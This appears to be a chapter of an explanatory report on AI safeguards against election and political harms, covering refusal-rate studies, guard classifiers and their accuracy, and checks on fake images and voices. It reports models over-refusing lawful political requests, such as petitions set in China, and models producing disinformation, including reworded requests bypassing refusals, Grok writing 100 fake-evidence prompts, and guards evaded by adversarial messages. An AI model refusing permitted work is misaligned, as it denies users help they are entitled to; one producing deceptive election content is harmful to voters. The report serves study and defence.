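Independent researchers have found much higher failure rates, though mostly with other models and other kinds of request. For *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 585 prompts about political and social harms in 34 countries. They started from documented historical events, such as the Stasi's surveillance networks, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate prompts from templates. They left out requests that could plausibly be innocent. A classifier then judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. The table shows how often the answers did so for the 74 prompts on propaganda and the 81 on political manipulation.

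| Model | Propaganda | Political manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 31% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 49% |

These are the rates for plain prompts, unlike the 97–98% that the paper's abstract gives for Mistral 7B. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and five are small models that people can download and run themselves.

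Every model did worse on propaganda than on political manipulation, and the published examples suggest a reason. One of the manipulation prompts is a request for a plan to infiltrate and sabotage a rival party, which is clearly deceptive. One of the propaganda prompts is a request for a national poster campaign that equates dissent with treason. Such posters are objectionable, but a government could put them up under its own name, so a rule against deceptive campaigns might not cover them. Some of the "failures" may therefore be answers that the developer's own policy allowed.

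In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues tested finished products instead of bare models. Over four days in November 2025, they submitted 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six chatbots through the public websites with default settings. An answer counted as disinformation if it presented a false health claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. On the 30 direct requests, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced none, Copilot and Meta AI each produced it 14 times (47%), and Grok produced it 19 times (63%). Rewording a request often makes refusal less likely. Gemini went from producing no disinformation on the direct requests to producing it for 58 of the 60 reworded ones.

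The study is good evidence that safeguards differ greatly between products and that they can get worse. Copilot had rejected all the direct requests in 2023. The study is weaker evidence about politics, because all six topics were questions that medical science has settled, such as whether sunscreen causes cancer. A model can identify a false answer to such a question from its training data alone. In the school bond example, every argument in the 200 posts may be accurate, and the only false claim is that 200 residents wrote them. A chatbot that reliably refuses to write false claims about vaccines might still write those posts.

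The lowest refusal rates come from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a small social network of AI agents, meaning models that act with some independence. One agent opened each run by publishing a post in support of a made-up claim. Ten models were tested on 540 claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write 13 of the posts (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 refused 3 (0.6%), and the other eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never refused.

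The study shows that doubting a claim is not enough to make a model refuse. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.5 for its view, it accepted only 2.6% of the 540 claims, yet it wrote a post in support of every one. The study did not test political lying, however. Typical claims were that Xiaomi had released a particular fitness band or that a Korean pop group had gained a seventh member, and the researchers told the model that it believed the claim. A model might reasonably treat the task as a role in a game, with little harm at stake.

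### Why the rates are so far apart

| Test | Who wrote the requests | What counted against the model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single election prompts | The company, from patterns in real use | Help with the harmful request | 0–0.33% (Fable 5.1) |
| Anthropic, election conversations | Policy experts, with a model playing the user | Inappropriate behaviour at any point | 10–12% (Fable 5.1) |
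| Pandey and colleagues, propaganda | GPT-4o, from templates | Fulfilling the request | 5–59% |
| Modi and colleagues, direct requests | Health researchers | A false claim without correction or disclaimer | 0–63% |
| Yu and colleagues, supporting posts | Researchers working with Claude models | Anything short of an explicit refusal | 97.6–100% |

A model's score depends heavily on who writes the test requests. Anthropic based its single prompts on things people had already asked Claude and judged the answers against its own policy, which Claude's training is meant to instil. A model that scores high on such a test has learned the company's rules for familiar situations. Outside researchers use their own definitions of harm, so a model can score low on their tests either because it breaks its developer's rules or because those rules differ from the researchers' views.

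A model's score also depends on which classifier judges its answers. Pandey and colleagues ran every answer through two, one that looked for fulfilled requests and another that measured how robustly the model had refused. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the first gave a score of 16% on propaganda and the second 32%. Tests also differ in how they count partial help. If a model writes a false article and adds a note that the claims are untrue, Modi and colleagues count the answer as safe, even though the user can delete the note. Anthropic's influence-operation test would probably count it as a failure if the simulated user was clearly planning to deceive people.

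In Anthropic's own results, the same model failed on at most one of 300 single prompts but in about one of ten conversations. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to fail it. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn, independently of the others, it would get through ten turns without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of ten). Real turns aren't independent, but the example shows that a model that scores 90% on conversations may still rarely go wrong on any single turn.

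Refusal rates also depend on whether researchers test a chatbot or a bare model. A chatbot comes with a system prompt and often with classifiers, and the company that runs it may not be the one that trained the model. In November 2025, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT on GPT-5.1. ChatGPT produced health disinformation for none of the direct requests, and Copilot produced it for nearly half. Part of the gap may come from training, since the model versions were slightly different, but what Microsoft and OpenAI added to the models probably accounts for some of it. Anthropic's refusal tests leave out the live monitoring that the company adds in production.

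### Refusing what the rules allow

The opposite mistake is to refuse a legitimate request. Recent Claude models almost never did this on Anthropic's 300 legitimate election prompts. Claude Fable 5 on Claude.ai had the highest rate, refusing two prompts (0.67%), and the newer Fable 5.1 refused none.

Even a 0.67% refusal rate for legitimate conversations could block more of them than there are violations. Before the midterms, Anthropic found one violation per 250 election conversations. At that ratio, 100,000 conversations would include about 400 violations and 99,600 legitimate conversations, and the model would refuse nearly 670 of the legitimate ones. The true number of wrongful refusals is likely to be much smaller, because Anthropic chose test prompts on sensitive matters, while many real users ask simple questions, such as when the polls close.

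Refusals can also be uneven. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed models' answers to daily questions during the 2024 presidential campaign. When asked to predict what share of voters would have a favourable opinion of a candidate, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time, declined for Kamala Harris but answered for Donald Trump. A typical refusal cited the aim "to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes", which applies equally to both candidates.

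This is weak evidence of favouritism, because all nine models that did answer about Harris overestimated her popularity, so it isn't clear which candidate a refusal would have hurt. Parikh and colleagues suspect that companies had deliberately made their models cautious about election predictions. If so, the companies seem to have accidentally applied that caution to only one candidate's name. Users who notice the difference can't know it was an accident, and developers can catch it only by measuring the refusal rate for each candidate separately.

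### Testing with opposing requests

To test a model for political bias, Anthropic gives it pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The September version of the test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. A Claude model grades the answers on three points. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers engage with the request in comparable depth and quality. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a single sentence for the other would score badly. The other two are whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

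In April, Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In September, the model behind Fable 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, and refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests to write humorous stories with a political message or to persuade the user of a position.

The test needs a separate refusal score because a model that refused both prompts in every pair would score as perfectly balanced. The refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. The same model refused 2.1% of the prompts in this test and none of the legitimate election prompts, presumably because asking for a persuasive piece for one side is closer to asking for propaganda than, say, asking for civic resources is.

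Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked. Answers that evade the request in this way do not register as refusals.

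Balance is also different from accuracy. If one prompt in a pair asks for an argument that an election was stolen and the other for an argument that it was fair, the facts may support only one. A model that treats both prompts identically will look even-handed but mislead users who ask for the false argument, while a model that corrects the false premise may score lower. And pairs of opposing opinions can't reveal a bias that affects both sides equally, such as a reluctance to discuss a particular country's politics.

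### The same request in another country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a reluctance in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 political requests, all for lawful, non-violent activities such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The researchers gave the resulting 216 prompts, in English, to ten models and counted explicit refusals. Four of the models came from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four came from American ones (two GPT models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two were smaller open models.

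| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition about a Canadian city, but declined when the request named Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution about politics can't explain the difference.

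Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. Organising made more of a difference. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests to organise people. This matches earlier research on censorship in China, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models were less selective than expected from that research, as they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The models could recognise the distinction. Three of the four were willing to classify all the requests, and those three correctly labelled criticism without organising 95.2% of the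 time.

Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, so regulation is an obvious possible explanation. The experiment can't confirm this, because the cause could also be the training data or safety training that spread to related topics. The experiment also doesn't show that Chinese models generally refuse political requests more than American ones. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and nearly a quarter of them produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

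The American models had the same problem to a lesser degree, refusing more than a fifth of lawful requests about China and none about other countries. They may have refused because organisers could be arrested, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. The refusal rate is an average over four models, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 refused. That model had a perfect score on Anthropic's April election prompts and 95% for even-handedness, but neither result would have revealed a tendency to refuse requests about one country.

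When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller, partly because the Chinese models became more evasive. In 23% of their answers, compared with about 2% in English, they referred the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified advice instead of helping or refusing. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap, though it was still narrower than in English.

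## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A guard classifier can block a request that the chatbot would have answered. It is usually a language model too, often a small one, trained to label text instead of replying to it. Because the classifier is separate, a company can adjust or replace it without retraining the chatbot.

### One pass through Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is a guard classifier from Meta that companies can download and run on a single graphics processor. Suppose a company uses it to check the request for 200 posts by invented residents. The company's software builds a prompt containing, in order, the task of looking for unsafe content in the user's messages, a list of 14 categories, the conversation so far, and instructions on the format of the verdict. Llama Guard must assess only the latest message. The first line of its output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If the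 verdict is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* (2025) defines category S13, Elections, as "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how people vote. If a chatbot answers that the polls close at nine when they close at eight, Llama Guard should output "unsafe" followed by "S13".

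The guard runs again after the chatbot writes its answer. This time the guard assesses the chatbot's answer, and its prompt also includes the request for context.

Llama Guard gives a verdict but doesn't block anything itself. The company's software reads the verdict and can withhold the answer, ask the chatbot to try again or pass the conversation to another check. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) therefore describes an "unsafe" verdict as a triage signal. The company also has to decide whether to let all messages through or block them all while the guard is down.

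Some companies check only prompts or only answers. Checking prompts stops a bad request before the chatbot writes anything, while checking answers gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking answers but led to more refusals.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of guards from the developers of the Qwen models, compared public test sets and found that they label prompts less consistently than answers. This is probably because some test designers accept a borderline prompt, assuming the chatbot will handle it well, while others want the guard to stop it. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids part of this choice by checking the answer token by token as the chatbot writes it, so it could stop the chatbot after a few fake residents instead of waiting for all 200.

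### From a score to a decision

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next token a score. A guard needs only two of these scores, *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe". A standard formula called the softmax turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

*P*(unsafe) = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*)

If *u* is 2 and *s* is 1, the result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Oblakov and colleagues choose the word with the higher score, which is the same as flagging every message above 0.5. An operator who can see the scores can choose a different threshold, such as 0.9, which would let this message pass.

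*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no clear evidence that classifier scores work as real probabilities, so a score of 0.73 can't be taken to mean that 73% of messages with that score are harmful. An operator therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on labelled messages, preferably from its own users.

Guards also differ in how much they let the operator adjust. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that lets the operator set the categories and a threshold between 0 and 1 for each call to the guard. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. To create this label, the developers trained two versions of the guard on differently balanced data, so that one tended to flag borderline items and the other to pass them. They then labelled the items on which the two versions disagreed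 as controversial.

### Fixed lists and custom policies

A guard with a fixed list of categories has learned them from labelled examples. Operators can sometimes describe a category differently in the prompt, as Meta allows with Llama Guard, but the guard's training still influences what it flags. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard keeps its own categories even when given a different policy.

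Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the operator's policy each time they run. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a set-up in which one message contains the policy and another contains the text to be judged. The guard writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. If a company drops a rule, as Anthropic did with voter targeting after the midterms, it can delete a paragraph from the policy instead of training a new classifier.

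Several guards from 2026 develop this idea. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a model that checks a message against each of the operator's rules in turn and names the rule the message breaks. Its developers trained it on the same content under different policies, relabelling the content for each policy so that the model couldn't rely on memorised categories. In tests with changing policies, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

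*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of long rulebooks. Its model finds the relevant policy in a tree that the operator can edit, then checks the message against that policy. It was correct in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases and took 58 milliseconds on average. The two accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't show which guard is better.

An operator who uses a custom policy is responsible for its gaps. If the policy covers false voting dates but omits fake voters, SingGuard may label the request for 200 posts as safe, because it judges requests by the rules it is given. Guards that write out their reasoning can also contradict it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that a guard can identify a harmful intention in its reasoning and still label the message safe. Guards also sometimes block messages that their own reasoning supports.

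### What the lists cover

Most published category lists barely cover influence operations. The table shows the closest category in several guards and services, and whether it would apply to 200 posts that make only accurate statements about the bond but are attributed to invented residents.

| Guard or service | Closest category | Would it cover the 200 posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Elections: incorrect information about voting and electoral systems | No |
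| Qwen3Guard | Politically Sensitive Topics: deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures | No |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, with the Aegis 2.0 list | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy | Perhaps, depending on how the guard interprets the category |
| WildGuard | Disinformation was part of its training data, but it reports only whether a message is harmful | Perhaps, but it would not give a category |
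| YuFeng-XGuard | Social Disruption and Defamation, plus the operator's own rules | Only if the operator adds a rule |
| SingGuard | Politically sensitive content and information manipulation, plus the operator's own rules | Reliably only if the operator adds a rule |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the operator's policy contains | Only if the policy has such a rule |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation model | None for elections or misinformation | No |

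Llama Guard's other categories don't clearly cover the posts. Defamation requires a false statement about a living person, and the residents are invented. Non-Violent Crimes includes fraud, but its examples of fraud are financial. Under the default list, the correct verdict on the 200 posts is "safe", although OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit them. If a single post gave the wrong closing time for the polls, the Elections category would apply, and Llama Guard would flag the answer for that false sentence but not for the 200 false identities.

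The Elections category also doesn't cover the post about the closed Elm Street polling place, which was true but left out where voters should go instead. It does cover an honest mistake, because the definition doesn't mention intent. Qwen3Guard's category applies only to the "deliberate creation or spread" of false information. As worded, that excludes the neighbour who misremembers a fact, but the guard has to infer intent from the text alone.

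An operator can add a category to Llama Guard's prompt, such as "content that presents invented people as real supporters or opponents of a political cause". Meta provides a template for custom categories. Meta's published accuracy figures are for the standard list, so the operator would have to test the new category separately.

### Accuracy by category

On English answers, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages, its average recall is 43%, with a false positive rate of 3%. These are averages over 13 categories, and Meta gives no separate figure for Elections. Meta warns that screening for Elections may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems for operators who are especially concerned about that category.

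Studies of guards often report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 64% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 0.71. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging only the most obvious cases.

Kang and colleagues compared the F1 scores of 19 guards on rules from more than 150 policies, including those of Instagram and other social media platforms. For each rule, a language model wrote messages that broke it. The researchers then had each message changed as little as possible to make it harmless. The two versions share most of their words, so a guard can't tell them apart by topic.

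On the Instagram rules, Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Simple averages of the scores in their appendix are lower, at about 0.64 and 0.24, but the gap is almost as wide. Two other categories also relevant to political deception, coordinated interference and misinformation and manipulated media, averaged about 0.36 and 0.41 respectively. The table gives the scores for six of the guards.

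| Guard | Hate speech | Identity misrepresentation | Coordinated interference | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| WildGuard | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Aegis Defensive (an older NVIDIA guard) | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation model | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

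These scores are less impressive than they look because half of the test messages were harmful. A guard that flagged every message would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. None of the 19 guards reached that level on identity misrepresentation. The third-best score in this category, 0.52, came from a small version of Llama Guard 3 that scored between 0.42 and 0.53 in every Instagram category, while flagging messages by coin flip would score about 0.50.

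The low scores don't prove that the guards can't recognise a false identity, because Kang and colleagues ran them with default settings. Each guard therefore used its own list of categories rather than Instagram's rules, and a guard without a category for false identities will miss most of them. Newer guards often have longer lists, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.05 with the first Llama Guard to 0.69 with the fourth. Across the social media tests, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%, so the guards missed more than half of the harmful messages. When deliberate attempts were made to mislead them, the five strongest guards passed between 20% and 93% of the harmful messages they had previously caught.

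The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for a political test of 1,412 Chinese prompts. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.19 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.18 for WildGuard. But the Qwen team wrote both the test and its guard's political category, so the comparison partly measures how well each guard matches Qwen's own idea of a politically sensitive falsehood. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's score fell to 0.72, which is lower than the 0.76 it would have scored by flagging every prompt, since 862 of them were harmful.

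OpenAI's moderation service also scores higher on its maker's own test set. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, its F1 was 0.79 on OpenAI's set and 0.10 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from other researchers.

Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guards in 2026. The median guard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless messages and missed 22% of harmful ones, although the test sets contain many deliberately difficult cases. They also tested their own guard on pairs of harmful and harmless Russian messages about the same subject. Its F1 was 0.88 for requests about military conflict, which was not one of its training categories. That is far better than the typical result for identity misrepresentation, perhaps because these messages contain more evidence of harm, such as a call for violence, while a false name can look like any other name.

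### Why political categories are hard

One difficulty is that facts change after a model is trained. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that Claude couldn't give correct dates for the snap elections France called that summer, because its training data ended in April. A guard's training data also has a cutoff, so it might pass an outdated answer or flag a correct one. It needs an outside source of current facts, which a later section discusses.

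A guard classifier can't detect a user's unstated intent any better than the chatbot can. More training won't help, because the information isn't in the prompt.

People also disagree about the correct labels. Oblakov and colleagues report that Aegis annotators agreed about 74% of the time. WildGuard reports Fleiss' kappa values between 0.55 and 0.72, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. These figures cover all kinds of content, and agreement is probably lower on political content. If a post claims that the school bond "will drive renters out of town", an annotator who opposes the bond may consider this a fair prediction, while a supporter may call it misleading. If most annotators are on the same side, the guard will learn that side's judgement as if it were neutral.

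Developers now leave much of the labelling to language models, but these can have political leanings too. *SingGuard* used models such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM to label examples and kept only those on which the models agreed. This filter removes random mistakes, but not a bias that the models share. Qwen and Kimi, for example, were among the Chinese models that refused most of the lawful political requests set in China. The filter may also discard contested examples that could teach a guard where opinions differ.

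### When almost every conversation is harmless

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. In 2024, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US election. Anthropic's 2026 figure for US conversations in its consumer app was 0.51%. Politics in general is more common, and *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 3.9% of the conversations in its collection as political.

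Precision can be calculated from three numbers. Let *h* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the guard's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Out of *N* conversations, *hN* are harmful, and the guard catches *rhN* of them. The other (1 − *h*)*N* are harmless, and it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *h*)*N*. When the correct flags are divided by all flags, *N* cancels out:

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

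This is Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that a conversation is harmful once the guard has flagged it.

For an example, assume that a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations and that 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are about elections. Assume also that 1% of the election conversations are harmful, which makes 50, and that the guard's recall is 95%. It will then catch about 48 of the 50. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

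| False positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 48 | about 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 48 | about 100 | 32% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the guard raises about 200 false alarms for every correct flag. For half of its flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 21,000 harmless conversations. To confirm such a rate, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a company would need to test the guard on around 60,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

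Some of the assumptions make the guard look better than it is. In Anthropic's data from before the midterms, about one election conversation in 250 broke the rules, or 0.4% rather than the assumed 1%. With 20 harmful conversations per million, the guard would catch 19 and still raise 10,000 false alarms. The assumed recall of 95% is also far above the 69% that Meta reports for Llama Guard 4.

The false positive rate is harder to judge because it depends on what people are talking about. The guard that Oblakov and colleagues built flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in one test. In another, it flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%) to people trying to get around a chatbot's rules. Everyday conversations about recipes and spreadsheets should produce fewer false alarms than most test sets, but harmless conversations about elections may well produce more.

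### Adding a slower second review

If the company in this example blocked every flagged conversation, a 1% false positive rate would mean refusing about 10,000 harmless users to stop 48 harmful ones. The company would do better to send flagged conversations to a second, slower check. Most of the guards that Oblakov and colleagues timed took less than a tenth of a second per message, fast enough to check every message. A larger model that reads the whole conversation, compares it with the full policy and writes out its reasoning takes longer and costs more, but it needs to read only about 1% of conversations.

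If this second check flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, it keeps 43 of the 48 harmful conversations and about 200 of the 10,000 false alarms, leaving 243 conversations, few enough for people to read. Precision rises from 0.5% to about 18%, but the system now misses seven of the original 50 harmful conversations instead of two or three.

The real improvement is likely to be smaller. The harmless conversations that the first guard wrongly flagged are probably difficult for the second as well, especially if both were trained on similar data. If the second check also flagged 20% of them, people would have to read 2,000 harmless conversations to find the 43 harmful ones. A second check is most useful if it has information the first lacked, such as earlier messages, current facts about the election or the account's other activity.

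The company could also use a topic filter to send only the 5,000 election conversations to the election guard. At the same false positive rate of 1%, the guard would raise 50 false alarms, about as many as its correct flags. But a topic filter makes mistakes too. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a keyword search matched 6.9% of conversations, while the classifier labeled 3.9% as political. The filter might also miss the start of an influence operation, such as a request for 200 names and occupations that doesn't mention a vote.

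SingGuard can carry out both stages with one model. In its hybrid mode, it first makes a quick judgement, stops if its confidence is high, and otherwise goes through the rules one by one. This saves time on easy cases, but the model also skips the slower reasoning when a high-confidence judgement is wrong.

A second review lets the first guard use a lower threshold and catch more harmful conversations, because a false alarm no longer means an immediate refusal. But the company still has to decide whether to hold back the chatbot's answer during the review. Holding it back makes thousands of harmless users wait, but if the company sends it immediately, the person who asked for the 200 posts may have them before the review is finished.

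## Requests for fake images, audio and video

A request for a picture goes through more checks than a request for text, because the system handles it first as words and then as an image. Suppose an opponent of the school bond asks a chatbot for a photograph of a man pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. No such thing has happened, but the opponent plans to post the picture as proof that the bond's supporters committed fraud.

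### From the prompt to the finished picture

A guard classifier first screens the request, much as it would any other message. If the request passes, the chatbot often rewrites it before sending it to the image generator, because a detailed description tends to give a better picture. One line about a man and a drop box can become a paragraph about his clothes, the street and the time of day.

Rewriting a request can make it safer, for instance by replacing a named senator with an unnamed one, but it can also make a fake more convincing. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested image tools in 2026 and found that they often added persuasive details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described this finding to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead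 of the 2026 US Midterms*. A check on the user's words would miss such additions. OpenAI's check on everything that goes into the generator should cover a rewritten prompt as well as any photograph the user uploads.

After the generator makes a picture, an image classifier inspects it. The classifier can detect things the prompt didn't mention, such as a well-known face or an official letterhead. If the picture passes, the system adds its marks and shows it to the user.

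The second check helps less if it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose the prompt check catches 60% of violating requests and the image check catches 70% of violating pictures. If their errors are independent, 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of violating requests get past both. But violating pictures that look innocent often come from prompts that look innocent too. If the image check catches only 30% of the pictures that the prompt check missed, 28% of violating requests get through.

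Audio and video need further checks. A voice generator receives a script and often a recording of the voice to imitate. The provider can screen the script like any other text and compare the recording with a list of protected voices. A video classifier has to examine many frames together with the soundtrack, because a single frame can be ambiguous. For example, a frame of a woman lifting ballots out of a drop box could show an election official or a thief, depending on what she does next.

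### Why names are easier to catch than events

A prompt for a picture of a presidential candidate usually contains the candidate's name, so a company can check prompts against a list of names and use an image classifier to look for the matching faces. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two major parties' tickets, according to a figure cited by Greene and colleagues (2025). ChatGPT prohibited images of political figures at the time, so the total would have included requests for joke birthday cards as well as fabricated arrests, and it doesn't measure attempts to deceive voters. It does show that a company can enforce a rule about names on a very large scale.

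A fake image of an unnamed man putting envelopes into a ballot drop box may not depict a real person, and the scene can be innocent, since many US states let people return ballots for relatives. The false part is the claim that this happened in a particular county, which the user adds later when posting the image. A magazine could print the same image, labeled as an illustration, with an article about fraud myths.

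An image generator can't check what caption an image will later be given, so a company that wants to stop fake images of election fraud has to restrict the subject. It can refuse every realistic scene of ballot tampering, but that also means refusing a magazine that wants one for a legitimate illustration. In 2024, ChatGPT Plus refused a reporter's request for an image of drop box stuffing, declining to make anything that might be seen as "promoting or depicting election fraud or illegal activities" (Michigan Public, 2024).

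The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit, got worse results that year when it tested ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio with prompts about candidates and voting. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 runs. Midjourney did worst, at 65%, although its guidelines prohibited images meant to influence an election. All four companies had rules against misleading content, so the failures were in enforcement.

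### Faces and voices of real people

OpenAI's rules on likeness depend on consent, Google's on disclosure and intent, and SpaceXSI's on whether the image shows the person in a false light. A rule based on consent allows politicians to make deepfakes of themselves. Robinson's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* discusses an AI-made video of Andrew Cuomo from his own campaign, to which he presumably consented.

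A consent rule protects the person depicted but does little for viewers. Robinson says the video wasn't meant to fool voters, but still sees a risk that it confuses people about what is true. Anika Collier Navaroli of the Columbia Journalism School worries that such videos normalise a technique that will do real damage when malicious people use it.

Consent is hard to check. A user can upload a photograph and say that the person in it agreed. Consent is easier to check for voice cloning, because the provider can ask the speaker to read out a random sentence and compare that recording with the uploaded one. This makes it harder to clone a politician's voice from a speech on the internet.

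US law covers only some of these cases. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The proposed Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which OpenAI supports, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. It would not apply to a faked recording of a school board candidate or to the man at the drop box, because neither is running for federal office.

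### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center's study, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, ran from February to August 2026. The chatbots it tested consistently rejected false election claims in text, but they and the other tools did much worse when the researchers asked for false evidence.

The researchers started with stories that come back every election, such as claims that mail ballots can't be trusted or that fake ballots turn up after the polls close. They first asked major chatbots how to make content supporting these stories as convincing as possible, and all of the chatbots helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would work in any generator, to see whether the process could be scaled up. Most of the chatbots refused on the grounds that this would spread deceptive material.

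Grok wrote all 100 prompts. Its replies included a warning that some of them could lead to civil unrest, but also a remark that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden told Hendrix that the remark probably came from Grok's system prompt, which its developer publishes and which lists forbidden subjects such as nuclear weapons. In later runs, Grok's replies left out the remark, but it still wrote the prompts. The other chatbots' refusals made little practical difference, because a person needs only one chatbot that will write the prompts.

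The researchers used these prompts to try to produce deceptive images, audio and video. The image tools included ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Runway. According to Ahmed, who worked on the study, every tool produced convincing fakes. One image showed a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. The fakes also included a memo on federal letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Norden was struck by how convincing the writing in the images was, because a couple of years earlier it might have given a fake away.

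Ahmed and Norden describe what the tools produced but not how often each one failed, and the failure rates may differ widely. Ahmed says ChatGPT made realistic fakes only "occasionally" in the first tests. A tool that complies once in twenty attempts still fails, but it takes a forger more time than one that always complies.

### Partial refusals that didn't last

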